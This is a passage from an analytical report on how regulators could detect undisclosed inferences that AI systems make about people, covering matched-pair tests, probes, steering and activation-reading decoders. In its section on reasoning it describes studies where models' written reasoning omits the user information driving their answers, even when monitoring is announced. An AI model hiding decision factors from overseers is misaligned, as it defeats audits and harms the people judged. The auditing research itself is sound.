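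Responsibility is often simpler to allocate for consumer assistants. The company that offers (e) or (f) may have trained the model, written the instructions and designed the memory, and it has no employer or bank to share responsibility with. If a shop builds the assistant on another company's model, the shop usually decides what the memory keeps and what the assistant may say about it. The shop doesn't need access to the model's weights to add the instruction that worked in Kaneko and colleagues' experiment, so by Horiuchi's criteria the duty to add it should fall on the shop.

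## Can tests of a model's answers reveal an undisclosed inference?

One ranking from the agent in system (d) cannot show whether it judged an applicant to be emotionally unstable. But an employer or regulator can run a matched-pair test, in which the agent ranks many letters that differ in a single detail and the results are compared. The test needs no access to the model's weights or activations, so it also works on models that customers can only use through a website. Economists have long tested human recruiters in a similar way, by sending out equivalent CVs under different names.

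### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to know how system (d) reacts when applicants describe a six-month gap in employment as "a difficult time".

1. The regulator collects 1,000 letters from applicants with such a gap.
2. It writes two versions of each letter. One contains the cue, "a difficult time", and the other says "a break between jobs". The rest of the letter stays the same.
3. It gives each version to the agent in a fresh session, alongside the same competing applications, and records whether the agent shortlists or rejects the applicant.
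4. It counts the pairs in which the two versions had different results.

Say the agent treats both versions alike in 910 pairs. In 60 pairs it rejects only the version with the cue, and in 30 it rejects only the version without it. Some of these 90 differences may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. But if the cue made no difference, random changes would go in each direction about equally often, and the regulator would expect roughly 45 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts are from an even split:

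(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10.

If the cue had no effect, a statistic this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). The regulator can therefore be fairly confident that the agent's decisions depend on the cue. The effect is a modest increase of 3 percentage points in the rejection rate (30 more per 1,000 decisions).

An even split would not have shown that the agent ignored the cue, because the cue might harm some applicants and help just as many others. The regulator could check for this by submitting pairs of identical letters. If the result differed in only 20 of 1,000 identical pairs, 90 differences would suggest that the cue matters, even if they split evenly.

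The test does not show that the agent inferred anything about anyone's temperament. The agent may have classed the phrase as unprofessional, or reacted to the mention of difficulty without connecting it to the applicant's character. If the cue never helps anyone, it accounts for about 30 of the 60 rejections and chance for the rest, but nobody can tell from the test which applicants were rejected because of the cue.

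### Testing many cues at once

A regulator may not know which details to vary. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a few applications and suggest details that might sway a decision. Language models then rewrote the applications with and without each detail, and the researchers used McNemar's test to check whether seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions differed between the two versions. About five in every 100 irrelevant details would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers divided the threshold by the number of details they tested.

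The researchers looked for details that changed the models' decisions but that the models rarely cited as a factor in their reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. In a test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the same level of debt as disqualifying in one version and acceptable in the other. In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured female candidates by roughly 3 to 5 points in at least one version of the test.

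These results show that a model can use a detail without disclosing it. They are weaker evidence of inference, because the loan applications stated the religion outright. The method also misses any detail nobody thinks to suggest, and it is hard to change one detail without changing others. An automated check discarded 42% of the suggested details for reasons like this.

### Identity or topic?

People usually reveal things about themselves less directly, for example by mentioning a holiday they celebrate. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how such hints affect film recommendations from five fairly small open-weight models. They wrote pairs of conversations that had the same structure and ended with the same request for five films. One conversation in each pair hinted at the user's race, gender or age without stating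 it, and the other had neutral remarks instead. The hints covered three racial groups, two genders and four age groups, with 50 pairs of conversations for each of the nine groups.

Recommendations changed significantly for seven of the nine kinds of hint in Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, for six in Mistral-7B and for four in Qwen3-8B. Hints that the user was Black or a child affected recommendations in all five models, but hints that the user was white did not affect them in any. When a conversation contained two kinds of hint, their joint effect was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Tests of one hint at a time may therefore poorly predict how models respond in real conversations, which contain many hints.

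Yan and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity, but they do not claim that the models inferred anyone's identity. If a user mentions Kwanzaa, an African American celebration, a model might recommend films about Black families because it has inferred that the user is Black, or only because the films are related to Kwanzaa.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, compared these explanations using more than 34,000 real conversations from two datasets whose participants had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes. They ended each conversation with a question, such as what salary to ask for in a particular job, and recorded three models' answers. Some demographic groups received significantly different salary recommendations, but the groups furthest apart differed by only $342 on average. Recommendations could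 differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's identity did. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that one model, Gemma 3 12B, recommended to two users:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

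A different topic added $173 to $194 to the gap, while a different group added at most $25. The models also had trouble inferring users' attributes. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven attributes from the conversations in one dataset. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. GPT-4 did much better with Reddit comments, but only on attributes a careful reader could work out.

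A topic can still act as a proxy for a group. Younger users talked about looking for work more often, and the models recommended lower salaries after such conversations. Young people as a group could therefore receive worse advice even if the models never inferred anyone's age. A ban on inferring age would not cover this, but a rule against age discrimination might.

### Different cues, different results

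If a model responds to what it has concluded about a person, different cues to the same attribute should have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled that a user was Black or white, or male or female, through first names, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. For race, they also rewrote the requests in African American English. They chose requests whose right answer did not depend on race or gender.

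Different cues often gave contradictory results. The researchers tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, one cue suggested that the model favoured Black users and another that it favoured white users, by margins too large to be explained by chance. The same happened for gender in eight of the nine. An auditor who relied on a single cue for race would have contradicted the majority of the cues about a third of the time.

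The model OLMo-2 gave noticeably different advice to users who wrote in African American English. But when the researchers asked it to guess these users' race, it never answered "Black". The wording may have changed its advice directly, without the model inferring their race. The test is not conclusive, because the model's guess is also an output and may not reflect everything the model has encoded.

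Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found that the choice of cue can determine whether a test detects differences between groups. They used six kinds of cue to signal a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models, and tested 24 combinations of task and attribute. When the user's name appeared in the system prompt (a chatbot's standing instructions), they found significant differences in only one combination. When users stated the attribute in their own message, there were differences in 20. Real earlier conversations, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, produced differences in nine. A company that could choose the cues for its own audit could therefore make its model look much fairer than it is in use.

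The spacing of cues can also affect a model's answers. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) found that four of six models were less likely to point users towards help when signs of a mental health problem were spread through a conversation than when they appeared close together. A test that puts all its cues into one message may therefore poorly predict how a model responds in a long chat.

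### Ruling out other explanations

A regulator can use these differences between cues to narrow down the explanation. The test of system (d) could include letters in which the applicant took time off because a brother was having "a difficult time". These letters contain the same phrase but are much weaker evidence of the applicant's own temperament. If the agent rejects these applicants just as often, it is probably reacting to the phrase itself. If it rejects only applicants who describe their own difficulties, and does so across several differently worded cues, it is more likely to be inferring something about them.

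Varying the task also helps. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can learn what a personal agent has retained about its user by making ordinary requests and watching its choices. If an agent recommends vegetarian restaurants although nobody mentioned diet, the user may be vegetarian, or the local vegetarian restaurants may be good. If the agent also orders vegetarian catering for a meeting, the first explanation becomes more likely. On the paper's benchmarks and by its own measure, combining evidence across tasks recovered more than six times as much information as the best existing attack.

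Li and colleagues present this as a threat to privacy, but a regulator could use the same reasoning to test assistant (f). The tester would start several conversations with the same remark about morning sickness, then make a different request in each. Nausea could explain why the assistant recommends plain food, but not why it would leave out retinol face creams in one conversation and unpasteurised cheese in another. Pregnancy would explain both omissions. The conclusion would still be less certain than in the experiments, where the researchers could check their guesses against what the system had retained.

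Assistants often answer in prose, so there may be no acceptance or rejection to count. Someone has to judge whether two answers differ in substance or only in wording, and human judgements are expensive. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, build on a method that combines a few human ratings with many ratings by an AI. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

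estimate = human average on a sample + (AI average on all pairs − AI average on the sample).

Suppose an AI rates how much the answers in each of 1,000 pairs differ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ratings average 0.30. People rate a random sample of 100 pairs, and their ratings average 0.20, while the AI's average for the same 100 is 0.28. The estimated human average for all 1,000 pairs is 0.20 + (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.22. The human ratings correct for the AI's tendency to exaggerate differences, and the AI's ratings show that the answers in the sampled pairs differed slightly less than those in the whole set. Emmenegger and colleagues also use human ratings from related comparisons to learn how the AI's scores correspond to people's, which can make the estimate more precise when human ratings are scarce. They used this method to test whether the substance of chatbots' answers about the 2024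 American presidential election changed when a chatbot received information about the user's demographics or politics.

### Does the reasoning mention it?

If a model's reasoning were complete, reading it would be much simpler than running thousands of tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning of 15 open-weight models was complete. They gave the models information about a user's outlook, such as liberal or conservative politics, and checked whether the answer followed that outlook and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The information came from the user's message or a tool, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

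All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to work out the outlook from raw material, and also when the information came from a tool. Both conditions apply to system (d), which opens letters with a tool and is given no summary of the applicant's temperament. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often. The experiment concerned users' own views rather than judgements of third parties, so the figures may not apply to hiring.

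A model's reasoning can be just as uninformative when the model is given the user's identity. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined this in an August 2026 study published by the AI research organisation Transluce. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can pass the user's email address to the model. The researchers supplied 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. They gave two Claude models tasks in which the user's identity should not matter, such as grading an answer or estimating the chance of solving a hard problem.

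When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, the models gave slightly lower grades (by 0.11 points out of 10) and were 1.5 percentage points less confident of solving the problems. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller changes in the same direction, so the employer explains only part of the effect. The largest changes involved particular individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model was 5 points less confident that it would act as it had said it would and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

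The two models' reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of it. They then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 models when the user appeared to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning, but the latest GPT and Claude models almost never did. The average effects were small and the tasks had no serious consequences. But audits normally use invented people, so they could miss behaviour that occurs only when a model recognises a real person.

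### Can one simply ask?

A regulator could also ask the model what it has concluded about someone. The answer might leave out an inference that the model used, or include one that it made up when asked. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home. A separate model then checked 143,616 claims about the users against the three facts. In a sample of these claims, it agreed with a human checker 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far beyond the facts.

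Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims rested on a stereotype or on nothing. The share was 27% for birthday presents and 58% for descriptions of homes, where the facts were little help. A model may invent a minimalist flat for a software engineer only because the task calls for a description. The claim is a stated inference, but it is poor evidence of what the model would use in another task.

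The models' checks of their own claims were also unreliable. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the separate checker found 49%. Kimi K2.5 overcounted, classing 58% as unsupported when the checker found 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, though with so few models this could be chance. Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from a single model, where they usually gave a fair indication of which contained the most unsupported claims. An employer could use them to decide which of an agent's notes to check first, but not to choose between two suppliers.

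The wording of the question also affects the answer. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the checker found errors in fewer than 5% of the inferences. The same models were far less careful when they used those facts in a task, so a regulator who gets a cautious answer from a model learns little about how it behaves when performing tasks.

Asking the model can even produce the inference that the regulator is looking for. If someone asks system (d) how emotionally stable the ninth-ranked applicant is, the model will probably give a rating, as system (c) does, even if stability played no part in the ranking.

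## Can a model's internal activity reveal an undisclosed inference?

An investigator can record the activations of the model behind system (d) while the agent does its normal work, without asking it anything. But the recording consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token of the letter. The investigator has to work out whether those numbers contain a conclusion about the applicant and, if so, whether that conclusion changed the ranking.

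### How a probe works

Researchers usually use a probe to look for an inference that a model has not disclosed. For example, an investigator might use one to test whether a model encodes that the writer of a letter is over 50.

1. The investigator collects letters from people whose ages they know.
2. They run each letter through the model and record the activations in one layer, usually at the last token. For Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, this gives 5,120 numbers per letter.
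3. Using most of the letters, they fit a weight to each of these numbers, so that the weighted sum is high for writers over 50 and low for everyone else.
4. They check how often the probe is right about the remaining letters.
5. They repeat this for other layers, because an attribute may be easier to read in some layers than in others.

Such a probe is often a logistic regression like the ones lenders use, but its inputs are the model's activations instead of a borrower's details. Probing does not change the model.

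Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could work out the writer's age by itself from traces of the text in the activations, which would prove little about the model. A simple probe, such as a weighted sum of the activations, can only pick up information that is already in an accessible form. If a letter mentions a hook turn, the probe might identify its writer as a Melburnian because the model has connected the two, or only because the activations still contain the words "hook turn".

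### Probes for a chatbot's user model

The best-known probes of this kind come from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for a "user model" in Llama-2-Chat-13B, meaning a set of things the chatbot had inferred about its user. They found no suitable collection of real conversations labelled with users' attributes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat make up 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. As a check, they had GPT-4 guess the users' attributes from the conversations. Its guesses matched the assigned age group in 88% of cases, and matched gender and socioeconomic status more often.

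The researchers then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activations at its last word. In conversations held back for testing, the probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

The added sentence prompts the model to form a conclusion, much as a direct question would. A second set of probes avoided this by reading the activations at the end of the user's own message, and was right 91% to 96% of the time. These probes are closer to what an investigator of system (d) would need.

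Chen and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model, adding a probe's weights to its activations to represent the user as, say, richer or poorer. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4 then had to match each of two answers to the kind of user it was meant for. It was correct in 93% to 100% of cases with the second set of probes and in 80% to 93% with the first. In one example, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

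The first set of probes was therefore better at reading the attributes but worse at changing the answers. An investigator can't assume that the most accurate probe identifies the information the model uses to produce its answers.

### Floors and ceilings

A probe's accuracy of 98% is weaker evidence if the task was easy. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe's accuracy with two reference points.

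The floor is what someone could predict from a limited description of the input, without using the model. The ceiling is what someone could predict from the whole input. For a numerical target T, such as a city's latitude, Garg defines the floor as the share of the variation in T that the limited description O can explain:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. No probe can beat the true ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the input. The normalised score is

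U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the limited description, and 1 means it recovers everything the input could reveal. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of the share of variation.

Garg used this to test a claim by other researchers that Llama-2 represents where places are. A probe on the largest version explained 0.91 of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Spelling alone explained 0.61, since a name's spelling is often a clue to its country. Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. This gives U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77, so the activations added considerable information beyond spelling. For places within New York City, spelling explained 0.33 and the probes explained 0.22 and 0.36, which is no clear evidence of information beyond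 the names.

The user attributes look more like the New York case. Garg trained a simple classifier on the wording of conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. It used the frequencies of single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters, without access to a language model.

| Attribute | Chance | Wording alone (95% interval) | First set of probes | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
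| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All the probes in the first set scored within the floor's margin of error, and all those in the second scored below the floor. The normalised scores for the first set range from −0.24 for education to 0.27 for gender. But the floor is 0.92 or more, so close to the ceiling that a difference of one or two points in accuracy changes U a great deal. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores here.

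The clues were in the imaginary users' messages, which alone produced almost the same floor as the full conversations. Some clues probably came from the style of the model that invented the users. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

Garg concludes only that the published accuracies cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, not that it lacks one. Testing whether it has one would require conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away. Chen and colleagues had argued that their probes weren't just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. That rise suggests the attributes become easier to read as the model processes a conversation, but the probes still predicted them no better than word counts did.

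Garg's comparison doesn't test the steering results, which are a separate kind of evidence. Those results show that pushing the model's activations in a certain direction changes its answers, but not that the activations had moved in that direction without intervention.

A regulator could use the floor on its own, since calculating it requires only labelled letters and no access to the model. If word counts from applicants' letters are enough to identify who is religious, then the letters themselves reveal religion. Under the Court of Justice's broad reading of Article 9, this may make the letters sensitive data, regardless of what the model encodes.

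### Probes for real conversations

Real people rarely state their attributes as clearly as invented people do. Their true attributes may also be the wrong labels for training a probe, because the model may infer something false. If an employer's model wrongly concludes that a calm applicant is unstable, a probe trained to recognise people who really are unstable could miss that inference.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used each model's own answers as labels. They gave three open-weight models about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them real conversations and the rest prompts written to get around models' safety rules. They then asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income, political orientation and emotional state. To reduce the influence of wording, they averaged the answers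 over several versions of each question with the options in different orders.

They compared two ways of training a probe. The first used artificial prompts with a greeting and a cue about the user, then an unrelated task. The second used the real texts and the models' own answers. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models. The F1 score measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and the version used here counts rare and common answers equally.

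| Training data | Tested on artificial cues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The first probe's score may have dropped partly because the labels changed, since it was trained to detect what users had stated and then tested on what the model had guessed. But the other probe scored about 0.7 on the same conversations, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. An auditor who trains a probe on sentences like "I am 60" may therefore find nothing in real letters even if the model encodes information about age.

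These results don't fully answer Garg's objection. The lower baseline for the natural probes was a set of random numbers, which is much easier to beat than a word count. The real texts may also contain words that predict the model's answer.

Holmov and colleagues then built a tool that can read and change what a model has concluded. It uses two copies of the model. The first copy reads the conversation, and the tool compresses that copy's activations into a "user vector" of 128 numbers. The second copy receives only a question about the user, and the tool adds the vector to its activations. Training adjusts the tool, but not the model, until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The second copy has no other information about the user, so its answers have to depend on the vector.

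Changing the user vector changed what the model said about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through this vector flipped 78% of answers to the intended alternative, for example from "male" to "female". Ordinary steering of the raw activations flipped 21%, and steering in a random direction flipped 13%. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, changed 27% of its answers even under random steering.

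The intervention was also imprecise. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve changed as well. If an investigator changed "emotionally unstable" to "stable" and the applicant rose in the ranking, the cause could be an accidental change to the model's representation of the applicant's income or education.

A reading can also reflect a default that the model applies to everyone. The user vectors for different people were very similar, and their average described, with low confidence, a middle-income European man with no interest in politics. An investigator who reads "middle income" from the activations would have to check whether the reading differs from this default before calling it an inference about a particular person.

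### From encoded to used

A model may encode an attribute of a user but make little use of it. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, encoded users' ages but was poor at stating them or adapting its answers to them. Steering the model towards the user's real age group improved its performance on both tasks.

Steering adds a signal that may not have been there, so it shows how a conclusion would affect the output if the model reached it. To find out whether a conclusion affected the output in an actual case, an investigator can remove the signal and check whether the output changes.

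Yan and colleagues tried this with their film recommendations, in which hints about race, gender or age changed what a model suggested. They ran each conversation and a neutral version of it through the model and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The size of the difference measures how much the hints changed the model's internal state. They measured it in the layers that mattered most, which they identified by copying activations from one run into another and checking how the output changed.

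The internal difference correlated with the change in recommendations. For hints that the user was Black, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across the five models when the change was measured by the share of films associated with the group. The highest correlation, 0.87, came from Llama-3-8B, with hints that the user was Asian and the change measured by how much the films' plots differed. Hints that the user was white had not changed the recommendations, and their correlations did not exceed 0.34.

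To test whether the signal caused the change, they removed it in three of the models:

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction associated with a trait such as hints about race, and v · h measures how strongly that direction is present. With α = 1, the formula removes the direction exactly. In conversations that hinted at both race and age, editing the race direction in Qwen3-8B lowered the share of race-associated films by about 13 percentage points, while editing a random direction changed almost nothing. Editing the race direction also worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made another model, Mistral-7B, personalise more.

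But the 13-point figure comes from α = 5, which does more than remove the signal. If v · h is 3, α = 1 removes the signal by bringing it to 0, while α = 5 brings it to −12. The effect grew steadily with α, so it would have been smaller at α = 1. An investigator who wants to know what the recommendations would have been without the signal should use α = 1.

Removal was not always selective either. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and attributes in which a conversation contained two kinds of hint. Content associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven of them, and content associated with the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven.

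Even removing the signal exactly can't show whether the model responded to the user's identity or to a topic such as Kwanzaa, because the signal may represent either.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the same idea to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they added realistic details to the task, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, several leading models favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, even when the prompt told the models not to discriminate. The models could also infer demographics from details such as a candidate's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In open-weight models, the researchers found directions associated with race and gender and set the model's activations along them to a neutral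 value for every candidate. After this change, the differences were usually below 1% and never above 2.5%.

This is the closest existing evidence to the test that system (d) needs, because the outcome is a hiring decision and the intervention leaves the application unchanged. However, it concerns race and gender, for which researchers can easily write contrasting examples, and nobody has such clear examples for emotional stability.

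Other researchers try to trace the steps from the input to the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that encoded the state, which the question does not mention, and steering these neurons changed the answer. The state is an undisclosed inference that the model uses, though it is about a city rather than a person.

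### Tools that describe activations in words

All these methods require an investigator to choose an attribute in advance. Newer tools use a second language model, often called a decoder, to answer questions about activations or describe them in ordinary language. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a decoder on pairs of activations and descriptions, so an investigator can ask it open questions, such as what the first model has inferred about the user.

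Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce adapted this tool to user models in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). To collect training data, they gave a Llama model a fact about a user, for example that the user exercises a few times a month. They then asked a question whose best answer depends on that fact, such as how many calories the user should eat, and kept only the cases in which the model's answer reflected the fact. The decoder received the activations from the question but not from the sentence that stated the fact, so it couldn't copy the fact from that sentence.

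The researchers tested the decoder on real conversations whose participants had reported their gender. For the 8-billion-weight version of Llama, the decoder identified gender correctly in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. For the 70-billion-weight version, the decoder was right in 47% of cases, while asking directly worked in only 26% with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve.

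These figures are low, since a random guess between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time. But the decoder is meant to find what the model has assumed, which may be wrong. So the researchers had the smaller model write a short biography and an obituary of each user, and kept the conversations for which both texts gave the user the same gender. The decoder's output matched that gender in 73% of these conversations.

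The researchers could not repeat this check for other attributes or for the larger model, because the requests themselves affected the result. When they asked Llama to write a story about the user, for instance, the main character was almost always a woman.

The decoder can also read activations accurately without identifying what drives the model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues built one version that read a single middle layer and another that read all layers, and the two identified attributes about equally well. They then altered the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, for example "Lebanon" instead of "Switzerland", and checked whether the model now treated the user as Lebanese. The model's behaviour often changed to match the new answer when they used the all-layer version, but rarely when they used the single-layer one. They also increased the activity of small groups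 of neurons that made the model treat users as French, Indian or South Korean. Both decoders detected the change, although their training had included nothing similar.

A decoder can be hard to trust because it is itself a language model whose workings nobody can easily inspect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) mention a design that addresses this by first passing the activations through a small set of learned concepts, so the decoder's answers have to be based on those concepts.

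Their own tool, which they developed at Anthropic, doesn't need labelled examples of what a model has concluded. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. An explanation that leaves out something important, such as the user's occupation, should make the activation harder to rebuild. The researchers measure success as

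1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on this scale, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The explanations mentioned user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation.

This can expose an inference that nobody was looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation the model replied in Russian, and the explanations suggested it had inferred that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This inference appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In four other conversations, the explanations likewise referred to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish well before the model switched to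 that language. The researchers then searched the training data and found foreign-language messages that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

The training data are independent evidence that the explanations were broadly right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise caution when such evidence is missing, because the explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable than isolated ones.

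The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they couldn't check claims about the model's conclusions that way. If an explanation of system (d) describes an applicant as "emotionally fragile", the model may have reached that conclusion, or the tool may have invented it or inferred it from traces of the letter in the activations. The tool is also a language model, so it can judge people from what they write. A word-count floor would not rule this out, because a word count is much worse than the tool at such judgements.

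### What an investigator could prove about system (d)

Each method answers a different question about the applicant whom the agent ranked ninth.

| Method | What it could show | What it leaves open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count floor | The letters themselves reveal the attribute | Anything about the model | Labelled letters |
| Probe that beats the floor | The model encodes more than the wording gives away | Whether the agent used it | Labelled letters and recorded activations |
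| Steering | The ranking would change if the model reached the conclusion | Whether the model reached it | Control over activations during a run |
| Removal | The ranking depended on a signal | Whether the signal is the attribute or something related | Control over activations during a run |
| Decoder or written explanation | Possible inferences that nobody thought to test | Whether a particular claim is true | Recorded activations and a second model |

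An investigator could first read the written explanations to find out what to look for, then train a probe for emotional stability and calculate a floor. Suppose the word count, which sets the floor, is correct for 70% of letters and the probe for 85%. With the ceiling set to 1, U = (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, which would be fairly good evidence that the model encodes something beyond the wording. The labels should come from the model's own judgements, because the investigator needs to know what the model concluded, not whether it was right.

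That would still be weak evidence about any one applicant. Suppose the model has encoded low stability for 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the probe is right about 90% of the people in each group. It will correctly flag 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900, so half of its flags will be wrong.

Removal is more useful for a single case, because the investigator can rerun the agent on the same letter with the signal taken out. If the applicant moves from ninth to fourth, and neither an ordinary rerun nor removing a random direction has this effect, then something in the signal probably lowered their rank by five places. The cause might still be the employment gap, because letters that describe a difficult time often mention one. The investigator could reduce this risk by calculating the direction from letters that all mention a gap and differ only in how they describe it, as in a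 matched-pair test.

This work requires either an open-weight model or the cooperation of the model's developer, so the employer could not do it through a provider's website. The developer would have to let the investigator record and change activations, or run the tests for the investigator. The investigator would also need the exact version of the model and everything the agent had read, because the activations depend on the agent's notes and search results as well as the letter.

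The methods need different amounts of computing. A simple probe needs little once someone has recorded the activations. Choi and colleagues trained their decoder for the smaller Llama on one specialised AI chip and the decoder for the larger one on eight. Anthropic's method requires training two further models, one with the same architecture as the model under investigation and the other a shortened version of it. An investigator would have to repeat much of this work for each new model, because a probe's weights fit only the activations of the model it was trained on.

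## What would a checkable inference rule require?

An investigator who can alter a model's activations may be able to show that an inference lowered an applicant's ranking. This helps the applicant only if a law restricts such inferences and lets someone collect the evidence.

### Encoded, used or stated?

A rule could apply as soon as a model encodes an attribute. The regulator would only need to show that a probe of the model predicts the attribute better than word counts do, not that anything happened to a job applicant. But the rule would cover nearly every language model, so a company using one to translate letters would have the same duties as an employer using one to rate applicants' temperament.

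A rule about stated inferences is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can read the agent's output and notes. It is also the easiest to avoid, because the employer could tell the agent to mention only skills and experience, and the applicant would still be ranked ninth. The rule might even make audits harder by giving companies a reason to suppress the sentences that would have been evidence.

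A rule about used inferences comes closest to the harm, but it needs causal evidence. For one applicant, the effect of an inference is

P(shortlisted without the inference) − P(shortlisted with it).

Legislators would have to set a minimum effect, since small changes in a model's activations can slightly alter its answers. They would also have to decide whether that minimum applies to the average effect or to the effect on each applicant, because an average of 3 percentage points could mean a slight disadvantage for everyone or a decisive one for three applicants in a hundred.

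The most workable choice is to restrict inferences only when they are used, and to treat a request for an inference or a statement of it as initial proof of use. If an employer asks system (c) for a stability rating and puts the answer in the hiring file, the regulator shouldn't have to run experiments to show that the rating mattered. The employer could try to prove that it ignored the rating. Causal tests would then be necessary only for systems like (d), where nobody asked for the inference and it isn't stated anywhere. Encoding alone wouldn't create liability, though in hiring it could be a reason to order a test.

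### Horiuchi's procedure

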